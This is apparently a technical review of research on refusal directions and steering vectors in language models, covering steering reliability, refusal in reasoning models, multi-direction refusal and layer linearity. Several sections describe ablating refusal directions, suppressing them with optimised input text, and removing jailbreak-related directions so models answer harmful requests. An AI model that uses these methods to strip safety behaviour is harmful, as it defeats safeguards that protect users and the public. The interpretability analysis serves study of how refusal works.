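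Researchers have since tried to predict which vectors work reliably. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested 36 of these datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the steering vector. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between separation and steering quality across 50 behaviours. The results are not directly comparable, because the first study compared the logits of two answer tokens, while the second scored how strongly written replies expressed a trait. A vector could reliably change a logit without changing the written reply much.

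*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) had more success with a measure of how well the output matrix can linearly decode a concept from the activations. The measure's correlation with steering success ranged from 0.72 to 0.87. Its justification relies on normalisation and the output matrix together being approximately linear, which is reasonable only while steering barely changes the activation's length.

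### From the first token to the whole reply

After choosing a token, the model adds it to its input and runs again. A first token such as "Sorry" makes a refusal likely, but "I" can begin either "I can't" or "I can". Some refusals contain no stock phrase. In *Look Before You Steer*, the phrase classifier missed 34 of the 80 replies that the judge considered refusals, including some that objected to a harmful stereotype without declining outright.

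In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) steered two models towards refusal by one standard deviation of the normal variation along the refusal direction. They measured the effect on the first token by comparing equal-sized sets of refusing and complying tokens, and the effect on the full reply by counting how often the models refused harmless requests.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the most effective vector raised the first-token log-odds by 0.85 and the refusal rate from 17.2% to 32.8%. In Qwen3 8B, it raised the log-odds by 1.10, but the refusal rate rose only from 6.3% to 11.7%. Some of this difference arises because the S-shaped curve that converts log-odds to probability is flatter at 6% than at 17%. If we treat each refusal rate as a single probability and add the measured shift to its log-odds, we would expect 32.7% for Llama, almost exactly the observed rate, and 16.7% for Qwen, much higher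 than the observed rate.

The agreement for Llama may be partly luck. With a plain refusal direction, the same calculation predicts a refusal rate of 28.0%, but the measured rate was 24.0%. When Miao and colleagues steered Llama along a random direction, the first-token log-odds rose by 0.30 but the refusal rate fell by 1.6 percentage points. They also steered only the last prompt position when measuring the first token, but steered throughout the reply when measuring refusals. The first-token score is therefore a useful but rough guide to the finished reply.

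### Refusals that form during reasoning

The first-token score does not work for reasoning models, because the first token after the prompt begins a chain of thought, not the reply. In the examples from *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 began with "Okay" or "Alright" whether they went on to refuse or comply.

In that paper, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi studied two of these distilled models, along with Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. For each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, they generated five chains of thought and then five replies from each chain. An automated judge scored each reply from 0 for a refusal to 1 for detailed compliance. If the decision to refuse or comply was fixed before the reasoning began, the choice of chain should not affect the scores. They therefore compared the standard deviation of all 25 scores for a prompt with the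 average standard deviation among the five replies from each chain.

| Model | All replies to a prompt | Replies sharing a chain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

These averages overstate the effect of the chain, because small groups tend to show less spread. If one reply in 25 scored 1 by chance and the rest scored 0, the standard deviation would be 0.196 across all 25 but average 0.08 within the groups of five.

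Individual prompts give stronger evidence. For one request about identity theft, every reply from two chains complied and every reply from the other three refused. If each reply were an independent coin toss, a split this clean, with two or three of the five chains complying, would occur less than once in a million prompts. In each of the two models they examined more closely, the team found at least 32 prompts with a similar pattern.

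To find where the outcome was settled, they cut these chains after each sentence and had the model complete each truncated chain ten times. In the distilled Llama model, the outcomes often stopped varying after the first sentence. For the identity theft request, an opening that treated the question as the model's own puzzle led to an average score of 0.98, while one noting that someone was asking the question led to 0.00. The same two openings led to 1.00 and 0.13 in the distilled Qwen model. In GPT-OSS-20B, the variation declined more gradually, so its outcome may not be settled at any single point.

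### Directions from the prompt and from the reasoning

The team then extracted two refusal directions for each model, one from the tokens at the end of the prompt and one from the tokens of the chain. The two directions generally had low cosine similarity. The team ablated each direction and tested the models on 24 prompts that all four models had refused. The table gives the average compliance scores after ablation.

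| Model | Prompt-end direction ablated | Reasoning direction ablated |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Both directions affected refusal in every model, but neither was consistently better. GPT-OSS-20B's score of 0.56 is hard to interpret because 40% of its chains never finished after the intervention and counted as 0. Its completed replies must have averaged about 0.94. Ablating the reasoning direction also lowered most scores on harmless reasoning tests, typically by 5–30% of their original value.

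Ablating the prompt-end direction could have worked by changing a decision made after the prompt, because the team ablated it at every token position, including throughout the chain. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) separated the effect of steering from that of the chain's text by steering a reasoning model while keeping its original chain fixed. The fixed chain partly counteracted the steering, which worked better when the model could write a new chain. A compliant chain written under steering also influenced the reply after the steering stopped.

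### What a prompt-end score cannot capture

A linear function of the prompt-end activation gives one number per prompt. For the identity theft request, it would give the same number for all five chains, although two led to compliance and three to refusal. At best it could predict the proportion of chains that end in refusal. A nonlinear function of the same activation would have the same limitation, because the differences between chains arise only when the model samples them.

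Even the average refusal rate need not respond linearly to steering. Suppose a chain opens in one of two equally likely ways, and the refusal log-odds are −5 after the first opening and 5 after the second, so the model refuses half the time overall. If steering adds 1 to the log-odds after both openings, the overall refusal rate rises only to 50.8%. If it instead adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing the second opening, the rate rises to 72.8%. Each step responds linearly on the log-odds scale, but the effect on refusal depends almost entirely on which step the steering changes. This would also explain why steering has little effect when the chain is fixed.

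Greedy decoding removes the randomness, so the prompt determines the reply, but it makes a first-order approximation less useful. A small change in the activation usually leaves the text unchanged. Near a tie between the two most likely tokens, it can change which one is chosen, and everything after that token may change too. The derivative of the written chain with respect to the prompt-end activation is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the ties, so it cannot predict when a change in the opening sentence will turn a refusal into compliance.

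Activations in reasoning models can still carry much information about refusal. For Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, *Refusal Steering* (2025) reports a correlation of up to 0.835 between an activation's position along a steering vector and the confidence of the refusal. At that correlation, a straight line would account for about 70% of the variation in confidence. The exact formula for the log-odds still applies at the first token of the final reply, but the activation there depends on the whole chain of thought as well as the prompt.

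## When refusal needs more than one direction

A linear fit along one steering vector can leave variation in refusal unexplained, either because refusal also depends on other directions or because it depends nonlinearly on the activation. These two possibilities are easy to confuse because either would make a single-direction account fail.

### Several axes can still make a linear score

Suppose later layers read two scores from an activation, a for violence and b for fraud. The model could combine them into a refusal score in several ways:

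- One axis: the refusal score is a, and b has no effect.
- Several axes, still linear: the refusal score is a + b.
- Non-linear: the refusal score is the larger of a and b, so the model refuses if either is high.

The scores a and a + b are both weighted sums, so each has a single direction of steepest increase. For a + b, that direction is the diagonal (1, 1), but moving along the violence axis or the fraud axis alone also raises the score. In general, a linear score rises along every direction less than 90° from its steepest one. Finding several directions that each cause refusal therefore does not rule out a linear score.

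With the maximum, the slope depends on the prompt. Raising b slightly makes no difference to a violent request, and the same is true of a for a fraudulent one.

The difference in means doesn't show that refusal depends on more than one direction. Suppose half the harmful prompts are violent and score (10, 0), the other half score (0, 10), and harmless prompts score (0, 0). The difference in means is then r = (5, 5), which matches neither kind of harmful request. If 80% of the harmful prompts were violent, r would be (8, 2), even though the model's rule for refusing had not changed. The table assumes that r = (5, 5) and that the model refuses when its score exceeds 4.

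| Case | (a, b) | Larger score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent request | (10, 0) | 10, refuses | 10, refuses |
| Fraudulent request | (0, 10) | 10, refuses | 10, refuses |
| Harmless request | (0, 0) | 0, answers | 0, answers |
| Harmless request, r added | (5, 5) | 5, refuses | 10, refuses |
| Violent request, r ablated | (5, −5) | 5, refuses | 0, answers |
| Slightly suspect on both counts | (3, 3) | 3, answers | 6, refuses |

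The two rules agree on the ordinary prompts in the first three rows, so a linear probe that checks whether a + b exceeds 4 would predict these decisions perfectly even if the model used the maximum. Ablation distinguishes the rules here, but only because of the threshold. At a threshold of 6, ablating r would also stop a model that used the maximum from refusing. Requests that are slightly suspect in several ways are more informative, but researchers tend to filter out such borderline prompts, as Arditi's team did.

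### Cones of refusal directions

Averaging activations gives only one direction for each layer and token position. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues used gradient descent to search for directions instead. They started from a random vector and adjusted it to meet much the same requirements Arditi's team had used to choose among candidate directions. One requirement was that ablating the direction should leave the answers to harmless prompts unchanged.

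This last requirement reduced side effects. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Ablating the difference in means lowered the score to 52.8, while ablating the direction found by the search lowered it only to 56.7. Across seven models, the search reduced this loss by about 40% on average, so the difference in means appears to include something unnecessary for refusal.

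The team then looked for regions of such directions, which they called cones. A cone consists of every combination of N perpendicular vectors with weights of zero or more. Two vectors give a quarter of a plane, and three give an eighth of three-dimensional space. The team optimised the vectors so that the directions between them would also control refusal, then tested 256 random directions from each cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

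The weakest directions in a cone became much less effective as the team added dimensions. This decline was smaller in larger Qwen 2.5 models. The team attributes the difference to larger models' longer activation vectors, which have room for more perpendicular directions. These vectors have 5,120 entries in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model.

A linear score would also produce cones that weaken in this way. Let w be the direction in which the score rises fastest. At best, w makes the same angle with all N perpendicular edges of the cone, and the cosine of that angle is 1/√N. This is 0.71 for two dimensions and 0.45 for five, so a step along an edge of a five-dimensional cone raises the score 45% as much as an equal step along w. Steps in directions between the edges raise it more. By this argument, even the 1.5B model has room for far more than five perpendicular directions, so the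 number of dimensions in its activations does not by itself explain why its cones are smaller.

The ablation results are harder to explain with a linear score. If the part of the activation that matters for refusal lies along w, ablating one edge of an N-dimensional cone removes only 1/N of the score, or a fifth in five dimensions. That would end refusal only if the prompt were already near the threshold or the effect built up over the many layers where the team applied the ablation. The cones are therefore weak evidence against a single linear score.

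The search may also have missed some directions. The team generated the target replies by intervening on the difference in means and used the same targets for every direction. They acknowledge that this may have made fully distinct mechanisms harder to find.

### When perpendicular directions interact

Ablating one direction leaves the component along any perpendicular direction unchanged. To test whether this still holds in later layers, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means. They then ablated each direction in turn on 128 harmful prompts and measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the other direction. The similarity fell in the later layers whichever direction they ablated.

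They attribute the interaction to non-linear transformations in the network. For example, an MLP neuron could output a + b − 4 when that is positive and zero otherwise, and add its output to b. For an activation of (3, 2), it outputs 1. Ablating a makes it output 0, so b is 2 in the next layer instead of 3, even though the ablation did not change b directly.

But a linear layer can produce the same effect. Suppose a layer adds half of an activation's first entry to its second. It turns (4, 3, 10) into (4, 5, 10), whose cosine similarity with the second axis is 0.42. Ablating the first entry beforehand gives (0, 3, 10) and lowers the similarity to 0.29. The interaction shows that the model does not carry the two directions forward separately, but it is evidence of non-linearity only to the extent that linear mixing cannot explain it.

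A stricter test is to remove both components. If everything after the intervention were linear, removing both at one layer would change any later score by the sum of the two separate changes. The neuron above fails this test, because removing a, removing b, and removing both each lower its output by 1.

The team ablated several directions together in Gemma 2 2B. Each added direction raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered, but by less than the one before. These results don't settle whether the underlying score is linear, because success rates would level off near their ceiling even if it were.

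For these combined ablations, the team used directions that are what they call representationally independent, a stricter condition than being perpendicular. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged in every layer. When the team added this condition to the search, they still found several directions that affected refusal more than random vectors did, though each new one was less effective than the last. Changing the model's input can also influence at least one of these directions. Text optimised to suppress that direction led the model to answer harmful prompts 36% of the time, about as often as ablating it did.

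Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. Their definition of independence supports a narrower claim, because it concerns how strongly the activations express each direction, not how the model uses them. In the earlier example, the scores a and b could be representationally independent even if the model combined them into a single decision, either by adding them or by taking the larger.

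### Directions for different grounds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. Joad and colleagues took each of their 11 directions from a different category of refusal, such as hate speech or unqualified professional advice. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions for safety and content policy were more similar to each other than to those for incomplete requests or requests beyond the model's capabilities.

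These differences are compatible with one linear refusal score. Suppose each direction combines a shared part of length c with a perpendicular part of length s that is specific to its category. The cosine similarity between two categories is then

c² / (c² + s²),

which equals 0.5 when the two parts are equally long. If only the shared part affects refusal, the directions will look different but have the same effect.

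This would explain why Joad and colleagues found such similar steering effects, but part of the similarity comes from a ceiling on refusal rates. By design, the unsteered models refused half of the harmful and half of the harmless test prompts. At the strength reported for Gemma, all 11 directions raised both refusal rates to at least 92%, which left little room for differences. In Qwen 7B, however, the direction for incomplete requests had almost no effect, leaving the rates at 50% and 47%.

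Ablation revealed larger differences. The team ablated each direction on harmful prompts from all the categories and counted how many refusals this removed. In Gemma, ablating a single category's direction removed 0% to 14% of refusals, but ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories removed 81%. The mixed direction removed 70% in Llama 3 8B and 87% in Qwen, again more than any single category's direction.

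The same simple model predicts that the mixture will work better. If the shared and specific parts both have length 1, ablating another category's direction halves a prompt's shared component. Averaging all 11 directions keeps the shared part at full length but shrinks each specific part to 1/11, and ablating this average removes the prompt's shared component entirely. A single linear axis, obscured by category-specific content, is therefore enough to explain why the mixture works so much better.

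However, a single direction may not explain all refusals. Joad and colleagues also report that ablating a safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals but left refusal rates of about 30–50% for non-safety requests. This is hard to reconcile with their other test, in which the core safety direction removed less than 15% of refusals in every model.

Differences in topic may account for some of the category-specific content. Son, Kim and colleagues wrote 213 sets of four prompts, matched in topic and wording, for *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. In each set, one prompt asks for something the model cannot know, such as the phone number of a fictional person, and another asks for something it should not provide. The other two are answerable counterparts of these. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79,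 higher than is typical among Joad's categories. The comparison is not exact, because Son and colleagues report the similarity at the layer where it was highest.

They also report that each unit-length direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along a common direction and 0.32 to 0.39 perpendicular to it. These figures add no evidence beyond the cosine similarity. They follow from it by trigonometry, because the common direction is defined as the one halfway between the two. Even two perpendicular directions would each have a common component of 0.71.

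Linear probes transferred less evenly between the two kinds of refusal. A probe trained to recognise safety refusals was 80–86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would score 50%. Son and colleagues infer that a shared component first determines that the model will refuse, that a later stage determines the grounds, and that knowledge refusals rely more on the later stage.

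The position of a probe's threshold could produce the same asymmetry. Suppose that knowledge refusals lie at 10 on a shared axis and their answerable counterparts at 2, while safety refusals lie at 5 and their counterparts at 1. A probe trained on safety has its threshold at 3 and classifies all the knowledge prompts correctly. A probe trained on knowledge has its threshold at 6 and misses every safety refusal, so its accuracy on the safety prompts is 50%. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a measure that does not depend on the threshold.

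### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

These directions for safety refusals could reflect either the judgement that a request is harmful or the decision to refuse it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished the two by comparing activations at two tokens. They used prompts where the model refused a harmless request or accepted a harmful one. For example, Llama 3 8B refused a harmless question about how to "strangle options" to make money. At the last token of the request, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the chat template, just before the reply, they grouped mainly by whether the model refused.

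These groupings are averages, and individual prompts do not always follow them. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier from the activations at the end of the request. It correctly classified 94% of the harmful prompts that Llama 2 7B had answered, but only 59% for Llama 3 8B and 55% for Qwen2 7B. In those two models, many of the harmful requests they answered also had activations at the earlier token that resembled those of harmless requests.

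The team took a difference in means at each token to get a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%.

To separate their effects, the researchers asked the model after each request whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly", whereas adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". The harmfulness direction therefore seems to change the model's assessment of the request, while the refusal direction favours a negative reply.

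This is good evidence for two axes, though some of the contrast may come from where Zhao and colleagues intervened. They added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to the whole input because adding it to the earlier tokens alone had little effect.

Their comparison of risk categories is more relevant to linearity. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. The team then subtracted different harmfulness directions from hate, harassment and violence requests and counted how often the model answered that the request could not cause harm.

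| Harmfulness direction subtracted | "No" answers |
|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
| Adult content | 100% |
| Average of all categories | 52% |
| Political campaigning | 32% |

The maximum from the earlier example behaves similarly. Subtracting the matching direction takes a violent request from (10, 0) to (0, 0), subtracting the average takes it to (5, −5), and subtracting the fraud direction takes it to (10, −10). The larger score is then 0, 5 or 10. The sum is 0 in all three cases, so a model that used the sum would respond the same way each time.

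A linear score with unequal weights could still explain the table if the political campaigning direction had a weak effect on every request. Such a score would rank the directions in the same order for every category of request. Zhao and colleagues state that the direction for the request's own category works best. If that holds across categories, the ranking would change with the request, and a linear score could not explain it. Their detailed figures cover only one category, so the evidence for a non-linear judgement of harm is only suggestive.

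### Many directions that feed one

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied which directions safety training adds. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. For each layer, they fitted an affine function Wx + b that predicts an activation after fine-tuning from the activation x before fine-tuning. They split the change, W − I, where I is the matrix that leaves x unchanged, into perpendicular directions ordered by how much each contributes to the change.

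After fine-tuning on example responses, a single direction accounted for most of the change in each of the first ten layers. The number of directions needed peaked around layer 20 and returned to one at the last layer. With preference optimisation, the number kept rising through the last layer. Neither result tests for curvature, because the method measures only the part of the change that an affine function can fit.

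In the later layers, the largest direction predicted whether the model would refuse. Smaller directions in the middle layers responded to features of particular jailbreaks. One responded to words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical", and tended to weaken the main refusal direction in later layers. Another responded to fictional scenarios combined with an instruction to begin the reply cheerfully. Removing this direction stopped the model from refusing jailbreaks that follow that pattern, but not other jailbreaks. Removing the main direction at layer 25 stopped all refusals.

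These results support the view that several directions in the middle layers feed into one later direction. They do not show that the combination is non-linear, because removing one term from a linear sum also has little effect on prompts where that term is small.

Another experiment by Pan and colleagues is harder to explain with one linear axis. They removed most of the smaller directions but kept the main one and any that closely tracked harmfulness. The model refused less often, even though its activations on harmful prompts moved along the main direction, away from those on harmless prompts. A linear score on that direction alone would predict more refusal. Either the smaller directions also affect refusal by another route, or moving too far along the main direction weakens refusal.

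### What a plot of activations can show

Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, claim more directly that refusal is non-linear. They recorded activations on harmful and harmless prompts in six models with up to 3.2 billion parameters, then used three methods to reduce the activations to a few dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) is linear and keeps the directions along which the data vary most. t-SNE and UMAP are non-linear and are designed to keep neighbouring points together, even if this distorts longer distances.

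The researchers scored the separation between the two groups on a scale where 0 means complete overlap and −1 means very strong separation. The best score for each model ranged from −0.40 to −0.51 with PCA, from −0.60 to −0.73 with t-SNE, and from −0.65 to −0.89 with UMAP. Because the non-linear methods, t-SNE and UMAP, always separated the groups better than PCA, the researchers concluded that refusal is non-linear.

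The conclusion does not follow, because the score measures how compact the groups are, not whether a straight line can separate them. For example, a straight line can perfectly separate two thin parallel stripes, one of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts, with the points spread evenly along each. But the paper's formula gives these stripes a score of only about −0.44, which is also the best PCA score for Qwen2 1.5B. The non-linear methods should score better on many kinds of data because they gather neighbours into compact clusters.

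PCA can also miss a linear boundary in the full activations. It keeps the directions with the most variation, which may reflect a prompt's length or topic, and can discard one that varies less but separates the groups perfectly. A more direct test would be to train a linear classifier on the full activations and compare it with a non-linear one.

Even a perfect plot of the activations would not show how the model uses them. Hildebrandt and colleagues labelled the points by whether the prompt was harmful, not by whether the model refused it. In the two-score example, the violent and fraudulent requests would form two separate clusters whether the model added the scores or used only the larger one. The sub-clusters they found among harmful prompts are therefore evidence of different kinds of harmful request, but they don't show which rule the model uses to decide whether to refuse.

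### How much non-linear classifiers gain

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, did compare linear and non-linear classifiers on the same activations. They started with an ordinary linear probe, froze it and added terms of higher degree. With z for the activation, the classifier up to second degree is

s = w₀ + w·z + zᵀWz,

where the matrix W gives a weight to each product of two entries. Without the last term, it is exactly the linear probe. Any improvement from adding that term therefore measures how much curvature helps.

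The example of the maximum shows when such a term is needed. At a threshold of 4, the model refuses requests at (5, 0) and (0, 5) but answers those at (3, 3) and (0, 0). No linear probe can reproduce all four decisions. If it classifies (5, 0) and (0, 5) as refusals, it must also classify their midpoint, (2.5, 2.5), as a refusal. If it classifies (0, 0) as answered, its score must rise along the diagonal from (0, 0) through (2.5, 2.5), so it must classify (3, 3) as a refusal too. The second-degree score a² + b² is 25, 25, 18 and 0 at the four points in the order above, so a threshold of 20 reproduces all four decisions.

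The team trained their classifiers on activations from four models with up to 30 billion parameters, using about 87,000 examples from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset with many deliberately misleading prompts. On some models, the polynomial classifiers were up to 10% more accurate than linear probes for some categories of harmful prompt, and they beat MLP classifiers of similar size by up to 6%.

In another test, Oldfield and colleagues computed the higher-degree terms only when the simpler classifier was uncertain. This performed about as well as always using the full polynomial and took only slightly more computation than the linear probe. The linear probe must therefore have been confident on most prompts, and the higher-degree terms must have mattered mainly for the rest.

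The gains are in detecting harmful prompts, so they do not reveal the rule by which a model refuses. The dataset's labels may favour a non-linear classifier, because a prompt counts as harmful if it belongs to any of several categories. Two of the four models were base models, which had not been fine-tuned for chat. The classifiers used activations averaged over all the tokens in a prompt, whereas the refusal directions described above come from single token positions. A similar comparison that used the model's own refusals as labels and included enough borderline prompts would test the linear account of refusal more directly.

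## How far transformer layers follow their first-order approximation

A middle-layer activation passes through many more layers before it affects the reply. If all of them responded linearly, only the final normalisation step and the softmax would add curvature to the refusal log-odds. Researchers have found that single layers are nearly linear for small changes. It is harder to say what happens when small departures from linearity accumulate over dozens of layers, or when the change is as large as those used to steer refusal.

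### Where a layer bends

Most of the arithmetic in a layer consists of multiplying vectors by fixed weight matrices, which is linear. The exceptions are normalisation, attention and the MLP's activation function.

Attention and the MLP both take a normalised copy of the activation as input. As with the final normalisation step, a change to the activation has a nearly proportional effect only while it is small compared with the activation itself.

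In attention, each token position produces a query, a key and a value, all linear in the normalised activation. The layer multiplies the current query by each available key to get a score, converts the scores into weights with a softmax, and adds up the values multiplied by their weights. The softmax and two products, query times key and weight times value, make the output nonlinear in the normalised activations. Changing only the current token's activation does not affect the earlier keys and values, whereas an intervention at every position changes the queries, keys, values and weights together.

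Most recent models use gated MLPs. Each neuron computes two weighted sums, g and u, passes g through a curved function φ, and outputs φ(g)·u. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) gives the first-order change in this output as

φ′(g)·u·Δg + φ(g)·Δu.

The first-order approximation of φ(g)·u leaves out the curvature of φ and a term proportional to Δg·Δu, which would remain even if φ were a straight line. For example, if φ(g) = g, with g starting at 2 and u at 3, raising both by 0.1 takes the output from 6 to 6.51, compared with a prediction of 6.5. Raising both by 2 takes it to 20, compared with a prediction of 16.

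A linear formula can also reproduce a model's output without approximating how the model responds to changes in its input. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a "detached Jacobian", which holds the non-linear terms in normalisation, attention and the activation functions at the values they take for one input. The resulting linear map reproduces the output almost exactly for that input, but not for inputs nearby. For f(x) = x² at x = 3, this method fixes one factor of x at 3, leaving 3x. This gives the correct value of 9 at x = 3, but at x = 3.1 it gives 9.3 instead of 9.61. The ordinary first-order expansion, 9 + 6(x − 3), gives 9.6 at x = 3.1.

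### The expansion and its remainder

Let F(x) be the output of a layer for the activation x at one token position, with the activations at earlier positions held fixed. For a change δ,

F(x + δ) = F(x) + Jδ + R(δ),

where J is the layer's Jacobian at x and R(δ) is the remainder. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) assume that near x the remainder satisfies

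‖R(δ)‖ ≤ ½L‖δ‖²,

where L limits how fast the Jacobian changes.

Part of a layer's linearity comes from the residual connection, which adds the layer's output to its input. The Jacobian is therefore J = I + C, where I passes δ through unchanged and C describes how the layer's addition responds to δ. If the addition did not respond to δ at all, the layer would be perfectly linear.

The relative error of a first-order approximation depends on which change we divide by. Suppose we shift a layer's input by a vector δ of length 1, what the layer adds to the activation changes by 0.2, and the first-order prediction of that change is wrong by 0.04. The error is 20% of the change in what the layer adds, but only about 4% of the total change in the activation.

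### How errors grow with depth

Suppose we perturb the activation entering the first layer and use the Jacobians to predict the perturbation at every later layer. Let δₖ be the true perturbation entering layer k and dₖ the predicted one. Then

δₖ₊₁ = Jₖδₖ + Rₖ(δₖ) and dₖ₊₁ = Jₖdₖ.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the error, eₖ = δₖ − dₖ:

eₖ₊₁ = Jₖeₖ + Rₖ(δₖ).

Each layer transforms the error it inherits and adds a new one. If the gain gₖ is the largest factor by which Jₖ can stretch any vector, then

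‖eₖ₊₁‖ ≤ gₖ‖eₖ‖ + ½Lₖ‖δₖ‖².

A gain slightly above 1 has a large effect over many layers. Forty layers with a gain of 1.05 can multiply an early error by about 7, and forty with a gain of 1.1 can multiply it by about 45. The perturbation grows too, so later layers add larger errors of their own. If every layer has the same gain and curvature and all the errors point the same way, the error after n layers, as a share of the predicted perturbation, is roughly

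ε(gⁿ − 1)/(g − 1),

where ε is the share after one layer. When g is exactly 1, this becomes nε. The table assumes an error of 0.1% after the first layer.

| Gain per layer | Factor applied to an early error over 40 layers | Total error after 40 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.13 | 1.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 4% |
| 1.05 | 7 | 12% |
| 1.1 | 45 | 44% |

These gains describe absolute lengths, but after normalisation the perturbation's size relative to the activation is what matters. If activations also grew by 5% per layer, a gain of 1.05 would leave that relative size unchanged.

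Real errors can be much smaller than the worst case. Suppose odd-numbered layers double the first entry of a perturbation and halve the second, while even-numbered layers do the reverse. Every layer has a gain of 2, so over 40 layers the bound allows growth by a factor of 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, yet the perturbation comes out unchanged. Errors from different layers can also point in different directions. Forty errors of length 1 add up to a length of 40 if they are parallel but only 6.3 if they are mutually perpendicular. L is also set by the most curved point in the neighbourhood, which most perturbations never reach.

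### Errors in a single layer

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, measured the error of the first-order approximation in Llama 3.1 8B. They took the vector a that one layer adds to the residual stream, perturbed the next layer's input by αa, and compared the change in what the next layer added with the change its Jacobian predicted. Across 46 randomly selected cases, the error was around 5% of the actual change for α up to about 0.1. This measure is stricter than dividing the error by the change in the whole residual stream, which includes the perturbation that passes straight through.

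They consider the approximation good up to α = 0.5, the largest value tested. If the remainder is mostly second-order, its share of the change should grow in proportion to α, reaching about 25% at α = 0.5.

Their main finding is that adjacent layers tended to add partly opposing vectors in five of the seven model families they studied, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the team doubled a, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed a, the next layer's addition tended to point along a instead of against it. The cosine similarity changed almost linearly as α went from 0 to 2, though this is weaker evidence of linearity than the 5% error, because cosine similarity ignores the length of what the layer adds. Above α = 2, the opposition began to weaken.

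The Jacobian shows which parts of *a* the next layer corrects. Patrawala and colleagues split its symmetric part into perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue λ. When a perturbation lies along one of these directions, the layer multiplies its component in that direction by about 1 + λ. Among the directions that contributed most to *a*, the eigenvalues clustered near −1 and 0.5, so the layer cancels some perturbations and enlarges others by half. Ten such layers would multiply a perturbation by about 58, but only if it lined up with an enlarged direction in every layer.

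This mechanism may be especially relevant to refusal directions, which researchers often extract from the template tokens between the instruction and the reply. In Llama 3.1 8B, these include the word "assistant" and a double line break. Across the model's 31 pairs of adjacent layers, Patrawala and colleagues counted an average of 12 to 13 corrections on these tokens, compared with fewer than 8 on words such as "sustainability". A vector added to the template tokens at one layer could therefore lose part of its effect in the next. The team suggests that this is why steering often needs large vectors, but did not test this.

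*FishBack* (2026) provides indirect evidence about longer moves. Its steering method changes an activation in 30 steps, using a Jacobian estimated once at the starting point. Re-estimating the Jacobian at every step took about 30 times as much computation and gave less accurate results, because the noise in each new estimate outweighed the change in the Jacobian between steps. That change was therefore small compared with the noise, but it may still have been large compared with the Jacobian itself.

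### Comparing Jacobians from different prompts

Skifstad and colleagues' steering method treats the layers as successive moments in time and applies the linear quadratic regulator, a standard tool of control engineering. At every layer, it compares the activation's component along a difference in means with a target value, then adds a correction at the last token position that accounts for how the change will carry through later layers. Computing new Jacobians for every token would be slow, so they computed one per layer, at the average activation for examples of the desired behaviour, and reused it for many prompts.

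To check whether this was reasonable, they computed the Jacobian of each layer for each of 50 prompts. A singular value decomposition breaks a Jacobian into pairs of input and output directions, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the input direction drives the output direction. A few pairs dominated each Jacobian. For every two prompts, they compared the strongest output directions, weighted by their singular values, to get a score from 0 to 1. They used random matrices as a baseline.

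In Gemma 2 2B, the scores for unrelated prompts reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but were lower in between. Scores for prompts about a single concept, "cloud", were more consistent, at about 0.5 in the intermediate layers. The team reports similar patterns in Qwen 2.5 3B and in Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters.

The score ignores input directions, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that a Jacobian from one prompt makes predictions that are 80% accurate on another. Suppose one Jacobian copies the first entry of a perturbation into the first entry of the output, and another copies the second entry into the first entry of the output. Their output directions match, so the score is 1. But a perturbation of (1, 0) produces (1, 0) with the first Jacobian and (0, 0) with the second. The score also ignores overall scale, so it would still be 1 if every response were twice as strong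 on one prompt as on the other.

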